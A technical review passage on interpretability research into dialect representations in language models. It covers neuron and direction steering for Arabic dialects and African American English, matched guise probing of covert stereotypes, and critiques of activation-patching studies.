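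| Dialect | ALLaM, selected (%) | ALLaM, random (%) | Fanar, selected (%) | Fanar, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 20.6 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Rabat | 19.3 | 18.9 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Beirut | 17.5 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Aleppo | 12.1 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Doha | 11.3 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Riyadh | 9.2 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 2.9 |

The selected neurons reliably beat the random ones for all six dialects in Fanar, but only for Cairo and Beirut in ALLaM. Arbitrary neurons would also produce much of the 21%.

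Coverage doesn't predict where neuron steering works, although low coverage is a plausible reason for weak steering. ALLaM's neurons for Rabat cover the direction no better than random ones, yet Moroccan is the one case where Gemini rated neuron steering above no steering. Fanar's neurons cover it better than random ones for every dialect, yet neuron steering lowered Gemini's rating for all four dialects tested. A more direct test would split the direction into the part the neurons cover and the part they don't, then steer with each.

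Another explanation is that the intervention multiplies activations, and multiplying zero by 4 still gives zero. If the dialect neurons are nearly inactive on an MSA prompt, rescaling them can't produce dialect, however much those neurons matter. Adding a direction doesn't have this problem because it can change activations that start at zero.

Studies of whole languages support this explanation. Tang and colleagues got LLaMA-2 to answer a Spanish question in Chinese by switching off its Spanish neurons and raising its Chinese neurons to their average activation for Chinese, instead of multiplying their activations. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of adjustment in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, measuring how often each made the target-language answer to a factual question more likely relative to the original-language answer.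 In a small Qwen model steered from Indonesian to Tamil, setting neurons to values recorded on Tamil text succeeded every time, while boosting them by their own activations in the current sentence succeeded about 1% of the time.

Closely related varieties may be difficult even with the better method. Using recorded values to shift output from Indonesian to Malay succeeded only 48% to 57% of the time in five of six tests, about as often as random changes would. Both explanations could therefore be right for Arabic. To separate them, researchers could set ALLaM's Egyptian neurons to their average values on Egyptian text and then give the model an MSA prompt.

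### Choosing between neurons and directions

A direction is the better starting point for measuring or changing a dialect as a whole. It needs only matched texts and an average, and it includes neurons that are too unselective for the entropy method to pick. When *CLaS-Bench* steered Llama 3.1 8B between whole languages, the difference of means also came first, with an average score of 84.5 out of 100 for answering relevantly in the right language. Neurons selected by entropy scored 80.1, a much smaller gap than in the Arabic study. The gap was large for Danish (90.1 against 53.7), which has close relatives among the other languages, but almost absent for Spanish and Portuguese, which are also closely related. Similarity between languages may make neuron steering harder, but it can't be the whole explanation.

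Neurons selected by firing rate failed, but another small set might work. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, choose neurons in the attention heads by their estimated effect on the output. They add a separate amount to each one and refine the set repeatedly, because neurons in different layers interact. On tasks such as naming a country's capital, adjusting 64 neurons gave Llama 3.2 3B an average accuracy of 89%, against 57% for a steering vector added at its best layer. They did not test dialects, but the result makes it more useful to ask how the neurons were chosen and adjusted than whether to use neurons or directions.

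Neurons that steer a concept well are not necessarily specific to it. Ernst and colleagues identified sets of neurons that steer 150 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, and 81 neurons belonged to more than 80% of the sets. A small set that made a model write in dialect could consist largely of general-purpose neurons like these, and switching it off could impair much of what the model does besides dialect.

Individual neurons may be most useful for locating a single grammatical marker. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, the choice between "he does" and "he do". Agreement is one way AAE differs from standard English, so a similar search might find neurons for that marker even if the representation of the dialect as a whole is distributed. The experiments that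 steer English models with an AAE direction can't show whether such neurons exist, because the direction combines all the markers in its training pairs.

Some of the Arabic results probably depend on the two models. Both specialise in Arabic, yet they differ in how tightly the neurons cluster, how much of the direction those neurons cover and how well the direction works on MSA prompts. A larger multilingual model could differ more. The advantage of directions over neurons selected by entropy has wider support, because *CLaS-Bench* also found it in another model and with a better way of adjusting the neurons.

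## Testing whether dialect representations cause biased or degraded outputs

Adding a direction can make a model write in a dialect, but that doesn't show that the same representation makes the model treat dialect speakers worse. Most studies have measured such harm without changing the representation that might cause it.

### Two routes from dialect to harm

Dialect could cause harm by two routes. In the social route, the model infers who is writing and applies a stereotype of that group, such as rating the writer of "he be working" as lazy. In the processing route, the model handles unfamiliar words and grammar less well, whoever wrote them. It might, for instance, misread "he be working" as meaning that he is working right now.

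The same output can come from either route. A model may rate a writer as unintelligent because of a stereotype, or because it failed to parse the text and the text therefore looked incoherent. Several tests would help to separate the two:

| Test | If the harm is social | If the harm comes from processing |
|---|---|---|
| Add typos to standard English until it is as hard to predict as AAE | Little harm | About as much harm as AAE |
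| Compare dialects that are equally hard to predict | A different stereotype for each | Similar effects for all |
| Use a model that predicts AAE better | Harm may persist | Harm shrinks |
| Remove information about the speaker's group from the hidden states | Harm shrinks | Harm stays |

None of these is decisive alone. Typos, for instance, might evoke their own stereotype of a careless writer. But anyone who wants to edit a model needs to know whether the harm comes from social stereotypes or from trouble processing the dialect. If the harm is social, weakening the link between AAE and the stereotype might leave comprehension intact. If it comes from processing, the model needs a better representation of the dialect, and removing the existing one would probably make things worse.

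### Judging speakers by how they write

Since 1960, sociolinguists have used the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) and called the result matched guise probing. The method uses only output probabilities and, despite its name, does not train a probe.

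They put a text into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability of each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They then compared AAE texts with standard ones:

association(x) = average of ln [ P(x | AAE text) / P(x | standard text) ]

A positive value means the model links the word x more strongly with AAE. The prompts never mention race. One setting used the 2,019 tweets and rewrites from Groenwold and colleagues. The other used 2,000 unpaired tweets of each kind from the corpus by Blodgett and colleagues, which is more realistic but lets topic differ as well as dialect. The tests covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

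The adjectives came from studies of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans between 1933 and 2012. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked AAE most strongly with "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4 linked it most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant".

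Hofmann and colleagues scored how strongly the models associated 84 occupations with AAE. The average score was slightly negative (−0.046), so the models were a little less likely to link AAE speakers with jobs overall. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the lowest scores, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the highest. The scores accounted for 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

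In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant:

| Decision | AAE (%) | Standard English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7 | 62.1 |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7 | 22.8 |

These figures combine the paired and unpaired texts, so part of each gap could reflect what the tweets were about. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two settings gave consistent results overall.

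Several of their findings suggest that the stereotypes come from social associations with the dialect rather than from poor processing of it. Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but had stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers, which poor processing would not easily explain. Further tests suggested that the stereotypes were not simply a response to any dialect or any departure from standard English. Training on human feedback made the models' stated views about African Americans much more favourable but had no significant effect on the covert stereotypes.

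Each of the eight AAE markers tested also evoked the stereotypes on its own, including habitual "be", "ain't" and the missing "is" in "he working". An editor therefore can't avoid the problem by targeting only slang or spelling, because markers that carry grammatical meaning also evoke the stereotypes.

### Matched guises in newer models

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* applied the method to housing. Ten open-weight models completed descriptions of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, based on one of 260 sentences in four varieties: standard English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. AAE and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives by similar amounts overall, but the adjectives differed. Compared with a neighbour who spoke standard English, the models were 74% more likely to describe an AAE speaker as "shady" and 135% more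 likely to describe a Pidgin speaker as "foreign". Across sentences and adjectives, the scores for AAE and Pidgin correlated at only 0.35 to 0.39.

The social route predicts different stereotypes for different dialects, but the study also found signs of the processing route. For a roommate, Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" by about the same amount, which looks more like a general disturbance than a judgement. The varieties that models predicted worst also attracted the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.923. With only four data points, one per variety, that correlation isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

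Who wrote the sentences may also have influenced the comparison. People wrote the AAE and standard American English sentences, while a language model wrote both Nigerian versions. Nigerian Standard English was the easiest variety for the models to predict, including standard American English, and they linked it with fewer negative adjectives. Both results could reflect the polish of machine-written text rather than the variety itself.

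The overall effects were modest. Dialect moved the scores only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as the researchers' baseline, a trivial difference such as whether the person likes red or blue. The case for bias therefore depends more on which adjectives changed, and how consistently they changed across models, than on the size of the changes.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, they scored the standard English tweets 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations higher on "articulate". The gap for "determination" was below 0.2. Showing both tweets together increased DeepSeek-V3's gaps by 52% on average, although it did not increase the gaps for some Llama models. An employer who asks a model to rank two applicants could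 therefore get more biased results than tests of single texts suggest.

The prompts were about the content of the tweet, not its author. The traits with the largest gaps, "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", can all describe wording. A model that had difficulty processing AAE, or that equated good writing with standard English, could give these ratings without inferring anything about the author. The words that Hofmann and colleagues found, such as "dirty" and "lazy", are much better evidence of a social stereotype.

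### Wrong answers and unstable rewards

Reasoning problems have correct answers, so accuracy on them measures a loss of quality more directly. On ReDial, Yang found that AAE lowered models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, more than twice as much as typos, odd capitals or translations did. In a separate test of eight models that reasoned step by step, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.7 points. Even GPT-5.5, one of the strongest of the eight, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%.

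Surprising text alone doesn't explain the loss. Deleting 15% of the characters from the standard prompts raised their perplexity by a factor of 2.06, compared with 1.65 for AAE, but reduced accuracy less than AAE did. Uneven tokenization doesn't explain the loss either. When Yang split every word into single characters, the gap between standard English and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four.

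A model may process AAE grammar badly in ways that random typos don't reproduce. The rewriting may also have made some problems more ambiguous, or models may give weaker answers to people they associate with AAE. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the model to restate each problem before solving it. Errors in the restatement would suggest that the model misread the grammar or that the problem was ambiguous.

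Yang also examined how models would learn from the two versions. Training changes a model's weights according to a gradient, the list of small adjustments that would make a given text more predictable. The gradients for an AAE problem and its standard counterpart had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated standard problems, so the form of the text affected the gradient more than its content did. But the similarity between a problem's AAE and standard gradients had almost no correlation with whether models got the problem right (−0.013), so it doesn't explain the wrong answers.

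Reward models, which score answers during later training, could add to the bias. Yang gave ten of them the same problems in both varieties, with the same correct answers. Eight had a statistically significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average they gave higher scores after standard prompts for algorithm problems (by 0.43) and after AAE prompts for logic (0.08) and planning (0.14). In one family, the preference reversed when the reward model was built on a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B instead of the base version. When individual words were scored alone as answers, words found only in the AAE texts scored higher than words found only in the standard texts.

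This test leaves out the most worrying case, in which a reward model gives an answer a lower score because it is in AAE. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so a penalty that depends only on the prompt's dialect would largely cancel out. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an earlier study by Mire and colleagues, which found that reward models were about 4% less accurate when the texts being scored were in AAE, and that they often preferred the standard versions.

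### How activation patching works

All these experiments change the text and observe the output. Activation patching changes the hidden states instead. The researcher first runs the model on the standard text and saves its hidden states. The next step is to run it on the AAE text and record an output, such as the probability of "lazy". Finally, the researcher runs the AAE text again, replaces one hidden state with the saved one and lets the model compute the rest. The effect can be expressed as

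effect = (patched − AAE) / (standard − AAE)

Suppose the probability of "lazy" is 0.06 for the AAE text, 0.02 for the standard text and 0.03 after patching. The effect is (0.03 − 0.06) / (0.02 − 0.06) = 0.75, so the patch removed three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch left the probability unchanged.

The conclusion depends on how much the patch replaces. If a researcher replaces the hidden states of every token at one layer with those from the standard text, the later layers receive no information from the AAE text, and the model predicts exactly what it would have predicted after the standard text. This happens at every layer, so it can't show where the model represents dialect. Replacing a single token's hidden state, or only its component along one direction, is more informative.

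### Language associated with women

The fullest attempt to connect a model's representation of a language variety with its effects on users concerns gender. Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in a hedged and a direct version. The hedged version used more features that earlier research associates with women: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The direct version used fewer.

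Four models tended to give simpler replies to the hedged versions, although the effect varied with the model and the type of document. These are averages for GPT-4, with the last two rows taken from a follow-up that also told the model what name to sign:

| GPT-4's replies | Email, hedged | Email, direct | Job application, hedged | Job application, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
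| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| School grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

The differences are consistent but small, at less than half a school grade, and easier text isn't necessarily worse. When GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own replies, it usually rated the two writers equally competent. Otherwise, it chose the reply to the direct version 25 times and the reply to the hedged version 11 times.

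Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not just mirroring the user's style, because the formality of a prompt accounted for at most 8% of the variation in the formality of replies. But the effect they want to explain is also small compared with that variation. The two versions of the prompts differed by about 15 points in formality and the email replies differed by 2.9, so a model that copied a fifth of the difference would produce this result. A better test would check whether the version still predicts the reply's formality after controlling for the prompt's formality.

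The rewriting may also have made the hedged prompts less realistic. Annotators rated their realism at 3.35 out of 5, against 4.33 for the direct prompts and 4.37 for real ones. One hedged request for a cover letter contains both "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?" within three sentences. The rewriting also turned some instructions into invitations to work together, and in the study's main example the model responds with a chatty introduction before the email. If the measurements included such introductions, part of the difference comes from text outside the document the user wanted.

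In the follow-up, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each prompt. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, while the wording had about the same effect as before. This counts against the idea that hedging affects the output by making the model infer that the user is a woman, since a woman's name should then have had some effect. It doesn't rule it out, because models can respond differently to a group's language than to the group's name, as Hofmann and colleagues found for race. Still, a simpler explanation is that the model adapts to the user's style.

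### What the probes and patches show

Van Koevering and Field trained probes on hidden states from Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, averaging the states over each prompt. The probes distinguished hedged from direct prompts with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5, and accuracy stayed above 96% from layer 1 through the final layer. For the gender of the sign-off name, the best accuracy was 71.7%, also at layer 5.

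They conclude that the model encodes names more weakly and does not use them. The lower score could also result from the averaging, because a name is only one or two tokens in a long prompt and barely changes the average, while hedges and pronouns occur throughout. Probing the hidden state of the name itself would be a fairer comparison.

The study describes name gender and wording as sharing a "representational space" but also as lying in largely separate subspaces, and the evidence establishes neither claim. Two properties can be easiest to read at the same layer without having anything else in common. Measuring the angle between their directions would test whether they do.

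An especially puzzling result is that the probe for hedged wording was right only about 50% of the time at the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything. The two versions contain different words, and each word has its own embedding. An average of those embeddings works much like a word count, so it should easily separate prompts full of "maybe" and "we" from prompts without them. The small scale of the embeddings can't explain the result, because the researchers standardised the inputs to each probe.

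A likely explanation for the reported jump from 50% to 96% is that the hidden states came from one token instead of an average. Chat prompts usually end with the same special token. Its embedding is identical for every prompt, so a probe could only guess, but after one layer of attention its hidden state can contain information about the preceding words. An error in saving the embeddings could also have caused the jump. Either way, the jump is poor evidence that the model first computes register in layer 1, because the words contained that information from the start.

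For the causal test, Van Koevering and Field replaced the hidden states of each hedged prompt at a whole layer with those of its direct counterpart. They measured how much the prediction of the next token changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln (P(t) / Q(t))

Here P and Q are the probabilities of each possible next token t with and without the patch. A value of zero means the patch changed nothing. The average was about 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the early layers have the strongest causal role in the effect of gendered language.

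This doesn't follow, because the patch replaces most of what the model has computed about the prompt, including its hedges, length, sentence structure and any detail that GPT-4 changed while rewriting. With a complete swap, the divergence would be the same at every layer. The decline in later layers suggests that the swap was incomplete or misaligned, which can easily happen when the two prompts differ in length. Some of the change may then come from mixing two prompts rather than from replacing one register with another.

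The size of the divergence is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A value of 6.5 means that the tokens favoured by one distribution are, on average, more than 600 times less likely under the other. Researchers would need to know how far apart the predictions for the two unpatched prompts are, and how much the output changes after a patch from another hedged paraphrase of the same request. They should also measure the formality of the whole reply, since a large change in the next token could just mean the reply starts with "Subject" instead of "Sure".

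Van Koevering and Field also steered the model at layer 5. Moderate steering toward hedged language produced more hedges, but equally strong steering away from it damaged the formatting. Doubling the strength in either direction produced repetitive nonsense. They take this to suggest that the register is entangled with features the model needs for coherent text. But steering too strongly can break a model in almost any direction, and they report no random directions for comparison. They also did not test whether steering removes the difference in complexity between replies to the two kinds of prompt, which is the effect they set out to explain.

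### A race feature in clinical notes

The causal evidence about race is stronger. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge notes through two Gemma 2 models and looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model activated on "African American", but also on mentions of gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police.

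They then increased this feature's activation while each model processed 500 summaries of hospital stays, and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 80 points in the 9-billion-parameter one. Increasing the activation of a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

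This is good evidence that the feature can affect the judgement, but two choices make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. They also required the model to state the patient's race before answering, so the steered model often wrote "African American" first, and those words could then influence its answer.

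Removing the feature's activity is closer to what a developer might want to do. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with particular conditions, and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | No change (%) | Prompt asking to avoid stereotypes (%) | Feature removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 99 | 84 | 73 |

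Removing the feature worked better than the prompt here, but it was less successful on more realistic tasks that involved reasoning about a patient's notes.

A feature for race may have little to do with dialect. Clinicians wrote the notes, which describe patients but contain little of the patients' own writing. The feature responds to descriptions of a person, whereas a dialect representation has to respond to the person's own language.

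Models can also respond in opposite ways to a stated identity and to dialect. Haq and Saldías gave two open-weight models the same tasks with either a statement such as "I'm Black Male" or an instruction in AAE. Stating a Black identity increased refusals, while the AAE instruction reduced them to almost zero. The only AAE was one short, slangy instruction that began with "Yo", so its casual tone could explain the drop. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model infers "this user is Black" from AAE and then behaves as if the user had said so.

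Researchers could test the connection by running AAE tweets and their standard versions through Gemma 2 and checking whether the race feature activates more on the AAE tweets. If it did, and removing it also weakened the stereotypes in matched guise probing, that would be direct evidence for the social route. If the feature did not activate but the stereotypes remained, the model would have to be linking dialect to them in some other way.

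### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have patched or removed a dialect representation and then repeated matched guise probing. So nobody has shown that the directions and features researchers find for dialect cause the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues measured.

Related studies each lack one part of this test. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* corrupts and restores hidden states to find the layers that matter most, which is more targeted than swapping a whole prompt. But it measures whether a model prefers an AAE or a standard continuation, rather than what the model predicts about the speaker. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give AAE tweets the ratings it had given their standard versions. This reduced the rating gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately and increased it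 for others, but it doesn't show which representation changed. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) uses matched AAE and standard prompts to study prompting and systems of cooperating models, but it also doesn't locate the source of the stereotypes inside the model.

Matched guise prompts are well suited to patching because they end with the same words, such as "tends to be", whichever version of the tweet comes before. Researchers could patch the hidden states of those words without having to align two tweets of different lengths. To avoid replacing everything the model has gathered about the tweet, they could change only the component along the dialect direction:

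h_new = h_AAE + [(h_standard − h_AAE) · u] u

Here u is the dialect direction scaled to length 1. The patched hidden state matches the standard one along u and is unchanged in all directions orthogonal to u. Random directions and directions for typos and informality would serve as controls.

The researchers would then measure the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent", and apply the same kind of patch while asking the model what the tweet means. If the stereotypes weakened but the model could still distinguish "he be working" from "he working", its association between AAE and the stereotypes would be at least partly separate from its processing of the grammar. If both the stereotypes and comprehension changed, that would suggest the direction carries information the model needs for comprehension. If neither changed, the direction might still be useful for detecting AAE, but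 it would not be a promising place to remove the bias.

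## Steering a model along a dialect direction

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* steers models with an AAE direction to reduce their preference for continuing AAE text in standard English, a narrower problem than stereotyping. Given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A writing assistant with this preference would nudge a user's AAE towards standard English. The researchers measured the preference, looked for layers that influence it, and reduced it by adding the dialect direction while the models ran.

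### Measuring the preference

The test sentences came from REAL-AAE, which pairs AAE tweets with standard English versions written by Gemini. The researchers split each standard version near the middle, where its meaning shifts, and used word alignment to find the matching point in the tweet. In one example, the AAE context is "I was finna call you later," and the continuation is "but I hadda finish my homework first". Each pair provides two contexts and two continuations. A model that adapts to the writer should favour the continuation in the same dialect as the context.

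All six models assigned higher probability to the standard continuations, even after AAE contexts. Spelling may explain part of this. A model that predicts AAE with certainty still has to divide its probability among "Imma", "I'ma" and "ima", while most standard words have only one spelling.

The researchers also asked the models to choose between the two continuations:

| Model | Chose AAE after AAE (%) | Chose standard after standard (%) |
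|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 61.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 43.4 | 71.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 40.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 30.4 | 79.9 |

Four models usually chose standard English after AAE. Gemma adapted to both dialects about equally, and DeepSeek was close to guessing.

These percentages depend heavily on where the sentences are cut. A different cutting rule raised Phi-4's 40.1% to 60.1%. The researchers attribute the rise to bad joins, where a continuation from the other version can repeat or drop a word, so the model rejects it for reasons unrelated to dialect. That is plausible, but it means these rates alone can't show that a model prefers standard English after AAE. The researchers therefore rely mainly on a log-probability score, which barely changed with the cut.

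### What the log-probability score measures

Let S and A be the standard and AAE contexts, and s and a the standard and AAE continuations. Two quantities measure how strongly a model favours the matching continuation:

b_S = ln P(s | S) − ln P(a | S)

b_A = ln P(a | A) − ln P(s | A)

The bias score, LP, is the average of b_S − b_A over all pairs. Written out in full,

b_S − b_A = [ln P(s | S) + ln P(s | A)] − [ln P(a | S) + ln P(a | A)]

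The first bracket adds up the standard continuation's log-probabilities in both contexts, and the second does the same for the AAE continuation. LP therefore measures how much more probable the model finds standard text overall. Adaptation to the context would be b_S + b_A, which LP ignores. Two invented models illustrate the problem:

| | Ignores the context | Adapts to the context |
|---|---|---|
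| ln P(s \| S) | −20 | −10 |
| ln P(a \| S) | −50 | −75 |
| ln P(s \| A) | −20 | −40 |
| ln P(a \| A) | −50 | −35 |
| b_S | 30 | 65 |
| b_A | −30 | 5 |
| LP | 60 | 60 |

The second model always prefers the matching continuation, yet it gets the same score as the first. The researchers treat scores near zero as a sign of dialect-matched behaviour, but a model that favoured the wrong dialect equally in both contexts would also score zero.

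Gemma adapted best to AAE in the multiple-choice audit, but it looks the most biased because it has the highest LP of the six models (89.3). Llama has the lowest, at 34.9. LP also sums log-probabilities over every token, so it tends to be higher for longer texts and for AAE spellings that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Reporting b_A separately would measure the preference after AAE contexts more directly.

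### Which markers go with the highest scores

The researchers grouped the tweets by the AAE markers they contain and compared the average LP of four groups. All four averages were positive in all six models. Syntactic markers, especially negative concord such as "can't nobody", had the highest average in each. Markers placed before the verb, as in "she done finished", generally came next, while nonstandard auxiliaries ("we was") and aspectual markers such as habitual "be" had smaller effects.

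The paper calls negative concord a trigger of the bias, but this comparison shows only a correlation. Tweets with negative concord may also be longer, angrier or further from standard spelling. The marker may also appear in the continuation, where it would make the AAE text less probable without triggering anything. A cleaner test would use a rule to add negative concord to the context alone and measure the change in b_A.

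### Finding the layers and adding the direction

The first of the method's three steps computes the dialect direction at each layer l from 7,000 pairs, using the hidden state h_l of the last token in each context. Scaling this direction to length 1 gives v_l.

The second step chooses the layers by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In 1,200 AAE sentences, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the AAE markers, with three times the standard deviation of those embeddings. They then restored the clean hidden state at one layer and one token, and measured

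R = b_A(noisy) − b_A(noisy, with one state restored)

If b_A is −40 in the noisy run and −34 after restoration, R is −6, so the restored state made the model favour the AAE continuation more. The researchers averaged R over sentences and tokens and picked the four layers with the most negative averages.

These layers seem to carry information that helps the model continue in AAE. They are not necessarily where the preference for standard English arises, since restoring their clean states weakens that preference. The noise also destroys meaning. For example, corrupting "ain't" hides the negation, so restoring a state may help just because it recovers the sentence's meaning.

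The third step adds the direction at the four chosen layers, for every token:

h_new = h_l + β × w_l × v_l, where w_l = R_l / (sum of R over the four layers)

Here β is the overall strength. If the four averages are −4, −3, −2 and −1, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Taken literally, the formula adds vectors whose lengths sum to β, which was never above 1. By comparison, Kialy and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with vectors up to 150 units long. Hidden states differ in scale between models, but this gap is large enough that the published formula may omit a scaling step.

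### Results on six models

The researchers compared steering with four alternatives on 2,000 new pairs. A zero-shot prompt told the model to treat the dialects as equivalent, and a few-shot prompt added four worked examples. Context-aware decoding gave the context more influence on the next token. The fourth alternative was fine-tuning with LoRA. Of the four, LoRA did best for every model except DeepSeek, for which the few-shot prompt did best.

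| Model | AAE-matched choices, unsteered (%) | Best alternative (%) | Steered (%) | LP, unsteered | LP, steered | Perplexity of standard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 | 48.2 | +4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 70.8 | 60.3 | +19.4% |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 57.3 | 49.7 | +2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 60.8 | +0.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 89.3 | 82.9 | +0.5% |
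| Llama 3.1 | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 | +1.3% |

Steering raised AAE-matched choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, which was 1.7 to 3.3 times the increase from the best alternative. LP fell by only 7% to 21%, so standard text remained much more probable overall. Even with steering, the models matched AAE contexts less often than standard ones.

The unsteered rates don't match those in the audit. Gemma matched AAE contexts 63.4% of the time in the audit but only 42.9% in this test. The researchers note that the two tests used different data, but a random sample of 2,000 pairs would rarely produce a gap that large. Some other part of the procedure probably changed, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

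The comparison also puts prompting at a disadvantage, because the zero-shot prompt told the model to judge "only on the underlying meaning rather than dialect-specific wording", while the test rewarded matching the dialect. An instruction to continue in the writer's own dialect would be a better baseline. In the audit, asking for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation changed AAE-matched choices by only −6 to +7 points, so a better prompt might still be less effective than steering.

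Phi-4 received the same vector whichever dialect the context was in, but steering seems to have made it more responsive to the context rather than just more likely to choose AAE everywhere. In the multiple-choice results, its AAE-matched choices rose from 39.3% to 58.3%, while its standard-matched choices fell only from 89.1% to 88.7%. If steering had shifted the odds of choosing AAE equally in both contexts, standard-matched choices would have fallen to about 79%.

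Tracing helped to choose which layers to steer. Steering four random layers reduced LP by only 30% to 70% as much as steering the traced layers, though part of this difference may come from the weighting, because the random layers had equal weights. Every version used the same directions. Without a test of random directions, or of directions for typos and informal standard English, it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to AAE. The authorship confound in REAL-AAE also applies, because the test pairs share it. A direction from machine writing towards human tweets could raise AAE-matched choices even if it contained little information about dialect.

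### Blind ratings of the continuations

Human ratings of newly generated text are less affected by this problem. Three annotators compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE contexts, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| | Steered (%) | Unsteered (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better matches the writer's dialect and style | 73.0 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
| Follows more naturally | 63.3 | 10.6 | 26.1 |
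| Contains exaggerated or stereotyped AAE | 5.1 | 35.2 | – |

This is the best evidence that steering improves what an AAE writer would see. Annotators were instructed to ignore capitalization and punctuation, which removed two obvious signs of machine writing. But they judged style along with dialect, so a more casual tone may have contributed to the first result.

The last row is surprising because if unsteered models defaulted to standard English, annotators would have had little AAE to call exaggerated. Evidently the models often attempted AAE and did it badly, which fits Dunlap and McCoy's finding that some models greatly overuse "ain't". The audit's account of models "correcting" AAE may therefore be incomplete, because caricature may be just as much of a problem when they write freely. The paper does not break the ratings down by model, so the improvement may not apply equally to all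 six.

### Judgements about speakers and comprehension

None of these tests measures whether steered models judge AAE speakers more fairly. Matched guise probing would, and the rating version by Kondapally and colleagues would need little change. That version also includes a condition in which the prompt names the dialect. Comparing results with and without the dialect's name could show whether steering changes the model's response to AAE wording, to the name, or to both.

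A model can get better at continuing a person's text while remaining just as biased about whether to hire them. Steering could even make its judgements worse, because it pushes hidden states further in the AAE direction. If the model's stereotypes depend on the same direction, it might judge the writer of an AAE text to be even more "lazy" or "aggressive".

The closest evidence comes from sentiment labels. Steering increased the share of tweets that received the same label as their standard version, from 0.51 to 0.65 in Llama and by at least 0.04 in every model. The researchers did not report whether the steered labels were more often correct, and higher agreement does not establish this, because a model that labelled every text neutral would also have perfect agreement.

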